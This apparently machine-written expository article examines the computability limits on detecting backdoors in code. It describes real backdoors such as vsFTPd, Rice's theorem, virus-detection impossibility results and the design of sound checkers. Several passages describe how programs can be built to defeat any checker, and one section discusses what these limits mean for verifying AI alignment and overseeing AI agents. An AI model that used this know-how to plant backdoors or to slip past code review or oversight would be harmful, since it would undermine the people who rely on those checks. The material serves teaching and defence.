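# Computability and cryptographic limits on finding backdoors by inspecting code

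## What a backdoor in code is, and what inspecting code can mean

A backdoor in a program is hidden behaviour that breaks the program's specification on inputs, or under conditions, known to whoever planted it. A program is a text of instructions that a computer can carry out, and it is often useful to treat it as a function from inputs to outputs. The specification is a statement of what the program should do. The input or condition that activates a backdoor is its trigger. The behaviour that follows is its payload, which typically gives someone access or privileges they should not have under the specification.

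Backdoors have been found in ordinary software. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) lists confirmed cases in the programming language PHP, the file server ProFTPD and the compression library xz, and others in the firmware (built-in software) of popular network routers.

One of the plainest cases is vsFTPd, a server for FTP, an old protocol for moving files between computers. In 2011 an intruder put an altered copy of version 2.3.4 on the project's official download site. Debian's *CVE-2011-2523*, an entry in that Linux distribution's security tracker, dates the affected downloads to between 30 June and 3 July. On a machine running the altered copy, anyone who connected and gave a user name containing ":)" (the trigger) opened a root shell (the payload), which is a command prompt with unrestricted rights over the machine. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My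 Git Yard*, print the short part of the planted code that opens the shell. A new function named vsf_sysutil_extra opens a network socket on port 6200 and waits for a connection. When one arrives, the function attaches it to the process's input and output and starts the system's command interpreter, so the person connecting can type commands. An FTP server should serve files to users who have logged in, so this breaks its specification under any reading.

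The intruder made little effort to conceal the backdoor. Help Net Security's *Backdoor in the latest version of vsftpd* reported that Chris Evans, who wrote vsFTPd, said the code was not obfuscated and any major redistributor would be bound to notice it. The backdoor was hidden mostly by the other changes around it. The altered release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines across five files, and seven of those lines, all in one file, revealed the backdoor.

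In *A Framework to Eliminate Backdoors from Response-Computable Authentication*, Dai, Wei and colleagues sort the triggers found in login systems by source. A trigger can come from user input, from global state such as the clock, or from the program's own memory of past events. With a clock trigger, a login module might accept anybody between 4:00 and 4:01 in the morning. In their example of the third kind, the module counts login attempts, and on every tenth one it computes the expected answer by a simple transformation of the challenge it has just sent. An attacker who always replies with that transformation gets in one time in ten without knowing a password.

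### Bugs, vulnerabilities and maintenance accounts

A bug is an unintended departure from what a program should do. If an attacker can exploit it, it is also a vulnerability. *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course Around the OWASP Application Security Verification* (2021) quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a vulnerability, which covers any weakness in an implementation that somebody could exploit. This includes weaknesses that somebody added deliberately, so a backdoor that lets an attacker in is also a vulnerability.

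Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* defines a backdoor as an intentional construct that compromises a system's expected security by giving access to privileged functions or information. It adds two components to the trigger and the payload. These are an input source, through which the trigger arrives, and a privileged state, which the system enters as a result of the payload. The payload can be very small. In one example, the program lets a user in if the password equals "_BACKDOOR_" or is valid, and the payload is just the jump from the "_BACKDOOR_" comparison to the logged-in state.

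Thomas and Francillon then model four views of the system, each as a set of states with transitions between them: what the developer built, what actually runs, what the user expects, and what an analyst reconstructs by taking the program apart. An intentional backdoor is present in the developer's view and in the running system but missing from the user's expectation. A maintenance account described in the manual appears in all four views. A manufacturer could therefore turn a backdoor into a feature by describing it in the manual, without changing the code. *Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) proposes a rival definition, under which a mechanism must pass three tests to count as a backdoor: intent and consent, which concern people, and access.

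Debugging access that a developer forgot to remove before shipping a product, such as a test login, is hard to classify. Kokkonis and colleagues count it as an unintentional backdoor, a category that Thomas and Francillon's definition does not allow. Thomas and Francillon also observe that many manufacturers explain away their backdoors as leftovers of this kind.

### Why formal definitions leave intent out

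A buffer overflow occurs when a program copies a user's input into a stretch of memory that is too small for it. The excess overwrites whatever lies next to that memory, and a carefully built input lets the sender take control of the program. A programmer might leave out the length check through carelessness or on purpose, and the code would be identical. Thomas and Francillon call the deliberate version a deniable backdoor and conclude that nobody can tell it from an accident on technical grounds alone. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), GitHub's report on software security, reaches the same conclusion and recommends looking for other evidence of intent, such as a hijacked account.

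Code can be evidence of intent. Thomas and Francillon analysed eleven real backdoors and found that in each one an explicit branch in the program led from the trigger to the payload, which they treat as proof of intent. One D-Link router skipped its login check for any browser that identified itself by a string containing "roodkcableoj", which is "joelbackdoor" backwards and hard to explain as a mistake. But inferring intent depends on judging what a person might write by accident, and that judgement can mistake an accident for a deliberate act. An iOS update that disabled iPhone 6 handsets with unauthorised repairs looked like deliberate punishment, but according to *Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2018), the cause was a glitch, which Apple later fixed.

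Barthe and colleagues use the term software doping for hidden functions that favour some party against the user or society. The category is wider than backdoors and includes printers that reject other firms' ink. They call intent "very difficult to decide", so they leave it out of their definitions and compare behaviour with a standard. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) states this mathematically. It writes S(p)(i) for the output of program S with parameter p (say, the brand of ink cartridge) on input i (a document). Someone must first choose a contract, which consists of a set of parameters that ought to work and a set of standard inputs. The program is clean if S(p)(i) = S(p′)(i) for every standard input i and every two parameters p and p′ in the contract, so a printer that stops when given a compatible cartridge of another brand is not clean.

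That definition does not rule out Volkswagen's engine software, which kept emissions down when it detected the official test set-up and let them rise on the road. If the test conditions are the standard inputs, the software behaves correctly on all of them. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore add a stricter condition, under which any input within a stated distance of a standard one must produce an output within a stated distance of the standard output.

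Their toy example shows how this works. Let x be the throttle position, between 0 and 2, and let the emission be x³ divided by twice the dose of cleaning fluid. The official test covers positions up to 1. An honest controller always injects a dose of x², so the emission is x/2 and never exceeds 1. The doped controller injects x² inside the test range and only x outside it, so it emits 0.5 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2. If the contract lets outputs differ by at most 1 for inputs up to 2 apart, the doped controller fails because these two outputs differ by 1.5, while the honest one passes. If the contract allowed a difference of 2, both would pass. The verdict always depends on the contract, so *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) calls software doped only relative to a chosen definition of clean.

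Cryptographers work the same way, with the advantage of public, exact specifications. *Cliptography* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2015) compares a malicious implementation of a cipher with a "reference implementation", and Bemmann, Chen and Jager study a model in which a watchdog tests each component before or during use. For most other software, a specification is harder to obtain. D'Argenio and colleagues point out that the manufacturer often writes both the program and its specification, and may not release the specification.

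In the simplest formal definition, a program P has a backdoor if it violates its specification on some input x. This definition also covers accidental bugs, so a checker based on it reports both bugs and planted flaws, and people have to tell them apart. It also misses any behaviour that a vague specification fails to forbid. However, it makes the presence of a backdoor a question about what the program computes, which a proof can address.

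### Three questions about a program

"Is there a backdoor in this code?" can mean several things, and later sections show that the answers differ. The existence question is whether the program P contains a backdoor, meaning that some x makes P break its specification. The search question is which x does this. The recognition question is whether P breaks its specification on a given x.

For vsFTPd, recognition means logging in as "anna:)" and checking whether port 6200 opens, and search means finding the smiley among all possible user names. A reader who finds code in a file server that starts a command shell can answer the existence question with some confidence before working out what triggers it. A successful search also settles existence, but a failed one does so only if it covered every input. Thomas and Francillon count a backdoor as detected only if the analyst's reconstruction contains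 the trigger, the payload and the path from one to the other.

Running the program and watching it is enough to recognize a backdoor only if the run ends and the observer knows what to look for. Ordinary automated testing mainly checks for crashes, and as Kokkonis and colleagues note in the ROSA paper, a well-made backdoor does not crash the program, so a tester could trigger it without noticing. They propose watching system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Their example is sudo, a Unix tool that runs a command as another user after asking for a password, doctored to also accept "let_me_in". Every wrong password should lead to the same system calls, those that print an error message, so a wrong password that starts a new process stands out.

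### Ways of inspecting code

The oldest way to inspect code is to read it, and reviewers of a program under development usually read only the lines that have changed. In static analysis, another program examines the code without running it. One such tool, Stringer, looks for fixed pieces of text that the code compares with its input, and ranks them by how much of the program's functionality can be reached only through a match.

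Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and judging what happens. Fuzzing is testing with many automatically generated inputs. AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, starts from a few examples, alters them at random and runs the program on each result. When an altered input reaches code that earlier ones did not, the fuzzer keeps it to alter further, which helps it reach code deeper in the program. Earlier versions got stuck on comparisons with a fixed value. If a branch opens only when four bytes of input equal a given constant, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. Newer versions can split the comparison into four comparisons of one byte each. Each correct byte then reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and can find the bytes one at a time, with only 256 possibilities for each.

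Symbolic execution is another way to find the same branch. It runs the program on an unknown instead of an actual input and records the conditions along each path. On the doctored sudo, it would find that one path to success requires the password to equal "let_me_in", and a solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions) would return that string as the input. Symbolic execution is more precise than fuzzing but much slower.

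These methods need different kinds of access. Reading, static analysis and symbolic execution need the code, while testing needs only the program's behaviour, so a tester can send inputs to a program running on someone else's machine. AFL++ falls in between because it must see which parts of the code each run reaches. Even when the source code is available, it may not match the code that runs. The altered vsFTPd archive contained compiled files beside the source, and in *vsftpd download backdoored*, a post to a security mailing list, Solar Designer (2011) asked whether those files matched the source. If they didn't, a build might use them and produce a different and cleverer backdoor than the one being discussed. He thought this unlikely, and suggested compiling the source afresh and comparing the results. Dai and colleagues mention a more thorough version, in which a doctored compiler inserts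 the backdoor while translating clean source code, so no review of that source will find it.

Any method of inspection can miss a backdoor or raise a false alarm over a clean program. A checker can avoid the first error by rejecting every program, or the second by accepting every program. Practical checkers have to choose which error to risk. A sound checker never passes a program that has a backdoor, but it rejects some clean ones. Lily, the tool that Kokkonis and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper, fuzzes each change to a project for ten minutes before the change goes in. Because a false alarm at that point can halt everyone's work, they built Lily to flag only behaviour that is both new and unusual for the program. They don't guarantee that it will catch every backdoor.

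## Why no algorithm can decide the question for every program

A perfect backdoor checker would read the text of any program and, in finite time, correctly report whether that program ever breaks its specification. An algorithm decides a yes-or-no question if it always stops with the right answer, and a question that no algorithm decides is undecidable. Whether a program contains a backdoor is undecidable, and the proof builds on an older result about whether programs ever stop.

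### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program p, started on a given input x, eventually stops. Running p on x answers the question if p stops, but while p is still running, an observer can't tell whether it will stop later. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans considers two ways around this, neither of which works for every program. Giving up after a million steps fails because some programs stop at step 1,000,001, and any other cut-off fails in the same way. Watching for the program to return to an earlier state, with the same memory contents and next instruction, catches some endless runs, because from there the program must repeat itself forever. But a program that keeps writing to fresh memory can run forever without returning to an earlier state.

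*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the standard proof that no algorithm can decide whether every program halts. Suppose an algorithm H could always tell whether a program halts on a given input. We could then build a program q that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text. If H returns yes, q loops forever, and if H returns no, q halts. When q runs on its own text, it therefore loops if H returns that it halts and halts if H returns that it loops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm exists.

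Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor this proof in Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with this result. Turing designed his machines to run forever. He proved that no algorithm can tell whether a program will ever print a given symbol, which is nearly the same problem, because one can alter any program to print a special symbol just before it halts. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

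### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that the same obstacle applies to nearly every question about what programs compute. A recursively enumerable set is a set of whole numbers that some program can list. Rice proved that if some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program that lists such a set, whether the set has that property.

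Computer science courses often state the theorem for programs that accept some inputs and not others. In the version in Grinnell College's *Rice's Theorem*, a set of course notes, a property of programs is undecidable if it meets two conditions:

1. The property is non-trivial, meaning that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.
2. The property depends only on which inputs the program accepts, so two programs that accept exactly the same inputs either both have it or both lack it.

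The second condition makes the property semantic, meaning that it depends on what a program computes and not on how the program is written. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain word.

For a login program, accepting an input means granting access. The property of interest is "on some input, this program grants access that the specification denies". Suppose the specification admits only a user who types "anna". The property is non-trivial, because a program that admits everybody has it and a program that refuses everybody lacks it. It also depends only on which inputs a program accepts, because two programs that grant access on exactly the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. The property therefore meets both conditions of Rice's theorem, so no algorithm can decide it for every program.

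For any program M and input w, we can write a login program that ignores what the user types, runs M on w, and lets the user in once M finishes. This login program admits everyone, including unauthorized users, if M halts on w, and hangs without admitting anyone if M never halts. A checker that could always tell whether such a login program wrongly admits someone would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

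The backdoor question needs a separate proof for programs that always finish. The clean version of that login program hangs on every input, so nobody would install it, and a buyer could insist on programs that are guaranteed to finish. That guarantee makes some questions decidable. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it admits "bob", because that is a non-trivial semantic property, but if a program is certain to finish, one can run it on "bob" and see.

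### A backdoor question about programs that always finish

Let the inputs be whole numbers, which is no real restriction because a computer can read any string of characters as a number. Let the specification admit only the number 7, which is Anna's password, and deny access on every other number. Given any program M and input w, build a program B that does the following on input n:

1. It simulates M on w for n steps, which means that it carries out M's instructions one at a time and stops after the nth.
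2. If M has halted by then, it grants access.
3. Otherwise it follows the specification, granting access if n is 7 and refusing it if not.

Suppose M halts on w after 1,000 steps. On inputs from 0 to 999, the simulation ends before M halts, so B follows the specification. On every input from 1,000 up, B grants access that the specification denies, so B has a backdoor and each of these inputs triggers it. If M never halts on w, B never grants access at step 2 and follows the specification on every input. So B has a backdoor exactly when M halts on w.

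Suppose a checker could decide, for every program that always finishes, whether it has a backdoor. We could then find out whether M halts on w by pasting M and w into a fixed piece of code to make B, and running the checker on B. This would solve the halting problem for every M and w, so no such checker exists.

B finishes on every input because it simulates at most n steps and then answers. It is also fast if n is the length of the input rather than the number the input encodes, because the running time then grows only modestly as inputs get longer. So the question is undecidable even for programs guaranteed to finish quickly.

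Using a programming language without endless loops doesn't help either, because B needs only a loop that runs n times, where n is known before the loop starts. Functions that can be computed with only such loops are called primitive recursive, and Rice ends his paper by noting that his theorem still holds when only these functions are allowed.

The proof requires a specification that denies access on infinitely many inputs. If it denied access on only a hundred inputs, one could check any program that always finishes by running it on each of them. A limit on the size of inputs would also make the question decidable in principle. A login specification with no such limit meets the requirement because there are infinitely many wrong passwords.

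Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, provides a more natural example. It holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A login program could follow the specification above but also admit any even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. This program always finishes, because it only has to try pairs of primes smaller than its input. It has a backdoor exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a perfect checker would settle the conjecture by processing a few lines of code.

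This example shows that the question can be hard, but it doesn't prove undecidability. The correct answer for any single program is either yes or no, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gets it right, even if nobody knows which. The question is undecidable because no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program.

### Confirming that a backdoor is present or absent

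If a program always finishes and some algorithm can apply its specification to any input, a simple search can confirm that it has a backdoor. The search runs the program on 0, 1, 2, and so on, compares each result with the specification, and stops at the first violation. If the program has a backdoor, the search will eventually reach a trigger. For example, when M halts after 1,000 steps, the search on B stops at input 1,000. If the program is clean, the search runs forever, and the person running it never learns that the program is clean.

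No general procedure can confirm that a program has no backdoor, even if it is allowed to run forever on programs that have one. Suppose such a procedure existed. It would stop and report "clean" on every clean program, and would never do so on a program with a backdoor. We could then alternate steps of this procedure and the search. Every program either has a backdoor or is clean, so one of the two would eventually stop and give the right answer. Together they would decide the backdoor question, which is impossible.

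A single violation proves that a program has a backdoor, but proving that a program is clean means ruling out a violation on every input. Hamkins and Nenu point out that halting is one-sided in the same way, since the finite record of a halting run proves that the program halts.

The same asymmetry limits mathematical proof. Hamkins and Nenu explain that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, proves every true claim that a program will eventually print a given symbol, because the record of the run can be turned into a proof. It likewise proves that B has a backdoor whenever B has one. If it also proved that B is clean whenever B is clean, a computer could confirm that any clean program is clean by searching through the possible proofs. No procedure can do that, so some clean programs have no proof of cleanliness in Peano arithmetic. Adding axioms can supply some of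 the missing proofs, but as long as the axioms are consistent and an algorithm can list them, other clean programs will still have none.

This leaves plenty of room for proving particular programs clean. Rice himself remarked that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

If a program may hang, the search could get stuck on input 0. It can alternate between inputs instead, running one step on input 0, then two steps on each of 0 and 1, then three steps on each of 0, 1 and 2, and so on. This still finds any input on which the program wrongly grants access. But it can't confirm that a program hangs when the specification requires an answer, because a hanging program looks just like a slow one.

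A program answers every input if, for each input, the answer appears at some step. Turing's central problem in 1936, whether a program will keep printing digits forever, has the same form, and Hamkins and Nenu show that it is strictly harder than the halting problem. For questions this hard, no general procedure can confirm either answer.

### Programs that contradict their detector

In the 1980s Fred Cohen, an American computer scientist, applied these ideas to malicious code. He defined a computer virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Like the formal definitions of a backdoor, this definition ignores intent, so he had to count a compiler that compiles a new version of itself as a virus.

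Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposes that a procedure D returns "true" for every virus and "false" for every other program. He then writes a program called contradictory-virus, which runs D on its own code. If D returns "false", the program infects another program, so it is a virus. If D returns "true", the program infects nothing and is not a virus, so D is wrong in both cases.

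The journal article *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) repeats the argument. Like the earlier text, it also uses the same trick to show that no algorithm can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. Let P1 and P2 be identical except for one line, and let each run a supposed equivalence checker on the pair. If the checker finds them equivalent, P1 prints 1 and P2 prints 0, so they differ. If it finds them different, neither prints anything, so they behave identically. This applies to backdoors because even with a trusted reference copy, which is about as exact as a specification can be, no algorithm can always tell whether another program matches it.

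*Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, credits Franz Steinparz with finding a small flaw in the contradictory virus. The program runs D, so if D is itself a virus, the program infects something by running it, and D can correctly return "true". Cohen's argument therefore rules out only detectors that aren't viruses themselves. The paper also notes that Cohen gave a more formal proof in 1989, based on the halting problem.

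Evans gives a proof of this kind, which turns any program P into a new program that runs P and then infects a file. If P halts, the new program is a virus. But if P is itself a virus that never halts, the new program is also a virus. Evans prevents this by redirecting P's writes to a temporary copy of the file system, so that P can't infect any real file.

Neither argument covers a detector that only has to work on programs that always finish. Evans's program hangs whenever P does. Cohen's program finishes only if D does, so D could run forever on it and still work on every program that always finishes. B avoids this problem because it counts steps and so finishes whatever M does.

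### A virus that no detector can recognize without error

Although no detector is right about every virus, Cohen argued that any particular virus has some detector that catches it, and he concluded that "no infection can exist that cannot be detected". His example virus began with the line 1234567, so a detector only had to look for that line. If an attacker changed the line to 123456, the defender would need a new detector.

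David Chess and Steve White's *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) shows that this is false if the detector must never make a mistake. According to Selçuk and colleagues, Chess and White describe a virus W that changes its own code as it spreads, so W is a family of programs. Each member contains a subroutine and spreads only if that subroutine returns "false" when run on the member itself. W can change this subroutine, and any code could end up in its place.

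For any proposed detector C for W, the family has a member whose subroutine is C. If C returns "true" on this program, the program doesn't spread, so it isn't a virus and C has raised a false alarm. If C returns "false", the program spreads, and C has missed a copy of W.

Cohen proved that every detector gets some program wrong, but that program can be different for each detector. Chess and White proved that there is a single virus, W, for which no perfect detector exists, even if the defender has a sample and has analysed it completely. A defender therefore cannot always wait until somebody catches a virus and then write a perfect detector for it. Chess and White's result implies Cohen's, because a detector that was right about every program would also be right about W. It also holds under a looser standard, where the detector may return anything on programs infected with other viruses,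 as long as it catches every copy of W and never flags an uninfected program.

Their result depends on forbidding false alarms. Someone who had analysed W could catch every copy by flagging every program with the same overall structure, whatever its subroutine, but would also flag some programs that never spread. Cohen had already suggested accepting both false alarms and missed viruses in exchange for catching many others.

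A similar result holds for backdoors. In the construction of B, let M always be the same universal machine, a program that can run any other program given its text. Hamkins and Nenu note that the halting problem is undecidable even for this one machine, when only its input w varies. The resulting login programs are identical except for the constant w. A reviewer could understand the code completely, including the line that wrongly grants access, and still have no algorithm to determine, for every w, whether any input reaches that line. The reviewer could reject all of these programs, but some of them would be clean.

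## What the undecidability theorem does not rule out

Rice's theorem and the proof about login programs both rule out an algorithm that always stops with the right yes-or-no answer for every program. They don't show that nobody can know whether a given program has a backdoor, or that analysing code is futile. Many writers draw such conclusions by dropping one of the theorems' conditions.

### Judging one particular program

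No algorithm can reliably work out from source code how an arbitrary program will behave, but somebody may still be able to analyse a particular program. *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source*, a forum post, criticises thought experiments in which one AI agent reads another's source code and works out how it will behave. The post states the general limit correctly, but then suggests that an agent therefore can't determine how another agent makes decisions, or even how it makes its own. This doesn't follow, because each agent is a particular program. One reply gives the counterexample of a program consisting only of "return 0", which plainly halts. Another objects that the post's argument would imply that nobody can show anything about any program.

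Specialists sometimes phrase the theorem just as loosely. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) summarises it as the claim that a computer can never decide "any non-trivial property" of a program by reading its code. This summary omits the condition that the property be semantic, and it can be read as a claim about each individual program. The formal statement that follows it is correct.

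The login program B admits everyone once a machine M has halted. No single method can tell, for every possible M, whether B has a backdoor, but a reader can tell for some M. If M is a loop that counts to 1,000 and stops, B has a backdoor. If M is an empty loop with no exit, it never halts, so B is clean.

Some individual programs are also hard to certify. For example, nobody can currently certify the login that accepts any even number that violates Goldbach's conjecture. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, and Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, ran a similar program for up to a million steps without seeing it misbehave. A reviewer could still reject the login because a login module has no obvious reason to add up primes.

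In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018) use the difference between handling one program and handling all programs to prove that no best sound checker exists. Suppose a sound checker fails to pass a certain clean program Q. Adding a line that passes any program whose text is identical to Q produces a better checker, which gets Q right and makes no new mistakes. Pérez-Acle proves that a sound checker always misses infinitely many clean programs, so these improvements never run out. If it missed only finitely many, one could add them all by hand and obtain a procedure that confirms every clean program, which is impossible.

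*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI systems that modify themselves. Despite its title, its argument allows for verifying a fixed system at a single instant. Its negative result is about automatically certifying that a system will stay safe as it modifies itself. Reviewers of ordinary software don't need such a certificate if they check each new version before it runs, although they must repeat the work each time.

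### Checkers that may answer "unknown"

A checker can always stop and never be wrong if it is allowed to answer "unknown". For programs that always finish, and a specification that an algorithm can apply, a crude checker could search for a violation for an hour, then search for a proof that the program is clean for another hour. It would report "backdoor" if it found a violation, "clean" if it found a proof, and "unknown" otherwise. The theorem implies that the checker will report "unknown" for some programs, but sets no minimum on how often this happens with the programs people actually write.

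Cousot and colleagues define a verifier that takes a program and a claim about it, always stops, and answers either "true" or "don't know". It is sound if it answers "true" only for true claims. Setting aside a few degenerate verifiers, they prove a version of Rice's theorem for claims about what programs compute. Under this theorem, a sound verifier can prove every true claim only if each claim holds for all programs or for none. The theorem still allows a sound verifier that proves many true claims but misses others.

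Interval analysis, a common technique, shows how false alarms arise. The tool records only the lowest and highest value each variable might take. Suppose a login program sets a variable called level to 0 for guests and 2 for administrators, and contains an old branch that opens a root shell if level is 1. The shell never opens, because nothing sets level to 1. But the tool records only that level lies between 0 and 2, so it can't exclude 1 and raises a false alarm. It would not miss a real case, because if some input did set level to 1, the interval would include 1. A more precise tool that recorded the exact values 0 and 2 would pass the program.

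Engineers have built sound tools of this kind for large programs. Cousot (2007) describes Astrée, which is designed to prove that C programs have no run-time errors, such as division by zero. It handles pointers and arrays, but not recursion or memory that the program allocates as it runs. Its guarantee covers only run-time errors, so it could correctly pass a login program that accepts a secret password but has no such errors.

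Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, proposes teaching students that Rice's theorem bears directly on automated code review and on checks that an AI system is aligned, and writes that "their guarantees can never be total". That is right if a total guarantee means a correct verdict on every program, and a vendor who promises one is making a false claim. But a sound checker can still guarantee, without exception, that every program it passes has the property being checked, although it can't also guarantee that it will pass every program with that property.

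McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues from the same theorem that companies can't govern AI agents by analysing the programs they run. He allows that better algorithms give better approximations, which will miss violations, raise false alarms, or do both. That leaves room for a checker whose only errors are false alarms. His argument is weaker where he lists content filters among the tools that the theorem limits. Rice's theorem is about programs, whereas a filter judges individual outputs, which are finite pieces of text. McCann acknowledges this and adds that nobody can define "harmful" exactly in ordinary language, which may well be true but is a separate objection that has nothing to do with undecidability.

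### Checking a claim and finding one

A reviewer might ask whether a program admits anyone except Anna, or whom it admits. Cousot and colleagues compare these two tasks. A verifier receives a claim about the program and tries to confirm it, while an analyser receives only the program and must produce a claim itself, ideally the strongest it can establish.

An analyser can also be used as a verifier if there is an algorithm that can tell when one claim implies another, which Cousot and colleagues assume throughout. For example, if the analyser reports that the variable level lies between 0 and 2, it follows that level stays below 5.

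One can turn a verifier into an analyser if there are only finitely many possible claims, by checking each claim with the verifier and keeping the strongest one it confirms. The verifier must be reasonably consistent. For instance, if it confirms two claims, it must also confirm their combination whenever that is one of the available claims. With infinitely many claims, no general method exists. The proof uses the claims "on input 0, this program stops within n steps", one for each n, plus an empty claim that is true of every program. The verifier can easily check any of these by running the program for n steps. But an equivalent analyser would have to return the exact number of steps if the program stops and the empty claim if it never does, which would solve the halting problem.

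It helps a reviewer to start from a precise claim. A reviewer asked to confirm that only Anna's password opens a session just has to check that claim, whereas one asked to find anything wrong with the code must first work out what the code does. This is one reason to require authors to state what their code does, and possibly to supply a proof. The checking can still be hard, and the verifier can still return "don't know".

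### Properties of the text

Rice's theorem covers semantic properties, but many useful questions are about a program's text. Cousot and colleagues give the example of program size, which an algorithm can find by counting. A reviewer would care more about whether the text contains a call to the network library. In a language where every call names its target explicitly, a tool can answer this by listing the calls.

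If a language requires every network call to appear explicitly in the program's text, a program whose text contains no such call can never make one, so a simple search of the text can prove that it never uses the network. A rule that rejects every program containing a network call will also reject some that never use the network, because the call may be in a branch that never runs. The search is unreliable in a language like Python, where a running program can assemble a library's name from fragments, or build new code as a string and execute it, so that a search for the library's name finds nothing.

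McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, gives "this agent only accesses approved APIs" as an example of an undecidable property (an API is an interface through which one program uses another's services). He calls the resulting gap in oversight a mathematical consequence and "not an engineering shortcoming". He nevertheless offers an engineering remedy, a language in which programs can't contact anything directly and can only issue requests. Each request is a finite item of data that the surrounding system compares with its rules before acting. Comparing a request with a list is decidable. The property remains undecidable for unrestricted programs, but a system's operators don't have to allow them.

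One of the replies to the forum post makes a similar point about Idris and Coq, two languages that can restrict programs to forms that are certain to halt. Halting is undecidable in general, yet these languages guarantee it by checking the text, at the price of rejecting some programs that would have halted. (The guarantee doesn't settle whether a program has a backdoor, since B always halts too.)

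Some properties are undecidable even though they aren't semantic. Running time, for example, isn't semantic, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022) describe two extensions of Rice's theorem that cover such properties. One, by Andrea Asperti, applies to any non-trivial property that depends only on what a program computes and on how quickly its use of time or memory grows with the input. So no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its running time grows at most linearly with the length of its input.

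Jean-Yves Moyen and Jakob Grue Simonsen weakened the condition in another way, by considering sets that include every program computing some particular function f, whatever else they contain. If an algorithm can decide membership of such a set, the set must also contain at least one program for every other computable function. If it contained no program for some function g, we could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own text, then computes g if the answer is "in the set" and f if the answer is "not in the set". This program can't be in the set, because it would then compute g, and the set has no programs for g. It can't be outside the set either, because it would then compute f, and the set contains every program for f.

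Now let the set be the programs that some checker passes, let f be the correct login function, and let g be a login function with a backdoor. A checker that always stops and passes every correct way of writing the login will also pass some program with that backdoor. So for every function, even the simplest login, a sound checker that always stops must reject some correct program. False alarms are therefore not limited to exotic programs about prime numbers. But an honest author whose program is rejected can often rewrite the function so that the checker accepts it.

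### Programs written to defeat the checker

Pérez-Acle tested whether the theorem matters only for contrived programs by generating 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, with between 4 and 24 instructions each. About 1.6% of them performed a forbidden operation. Running each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but running each for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

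This is little reassurance about backdoors, because an adversary writes them. Random programs that misbehave do so early, but an attacker can delay the payload until step one million by changing a constant. An attacker who knows how the checker works can also target its weak points.

Pérez-Acle shows how to construct, for any sound checker, a safe program that the checker fails to clear. Like Cohen's contradictory virus, his program q contains a copy of the checker. It searches for a certificate by which the checker would approve q itself, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Approving q would therefore be a mistake, so a sound checker never does it, and q never finds a certificate or performs the operation. For four sound checkers of 64 to 409 characters, q was only 938 to 949 characters longer than the checker.

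Improving the checker can't eliminate "unknown" verdicts, because for every improved checker the recipe produces a new program that that checker can't clear.

### Refusing whatever is not shown clean

The reviewer can defend against this by refusing q. A reviewer who runs only programs that a sound checker has proved clean treats "unknown" as a rejection. A hostile author can then submit any number of programs that the checker can't decide, and none of them will run. Undecidability instead burdens honest authors, whose clean code is rejected when the checker can't prove it clean.

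According to Pérez-Acle, this policy can work exactly when there is an algorithm that always reaches a decision, accepts every program the reviewer is obliged to accept, and accepts only clean programs. If the reviewer must accept every clean program, no such algorithm exists, because whether a program is clean is undecidable. If the reviewer must accept only programs of a recognisable form, the task can be easy. His smallest example is the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, which are all harmless and which a tool can easily recognise. A practical example is eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel (its core). The eBPF verifier admits only programs it can prove safe.

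How much safe code such a rule rejects depends on the property and the checker. Pérez-Acle counted all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions on his machine, and his sound methods certified 98.2% of them as never performing the forbidden operation. For a confidentiality rule, which requires that a program's published output not depend on a secret, the methods certified only 42.6% of the programs whose behaviour he could determine. Cruder rules reject more safe code, and on small machine models with a fixed number of states, the rule "the forbidden operation appears nowhere" accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. These percentages don't predict how much safe code the rules would reject in real software, because programs written by people differ greatly from exhaustive lists of tiny ones.

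The policy also requires a reviewer who is free to reject code. The designer of a new plug-in system can require every plug-in to be written in a form the checker can handle, but a company that already depends on a million lines of code written without a checker in mind would have to rewrite much of it or run it without a proof.

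## Programs with bounded inputs: decidable in principle, infeasible in practice

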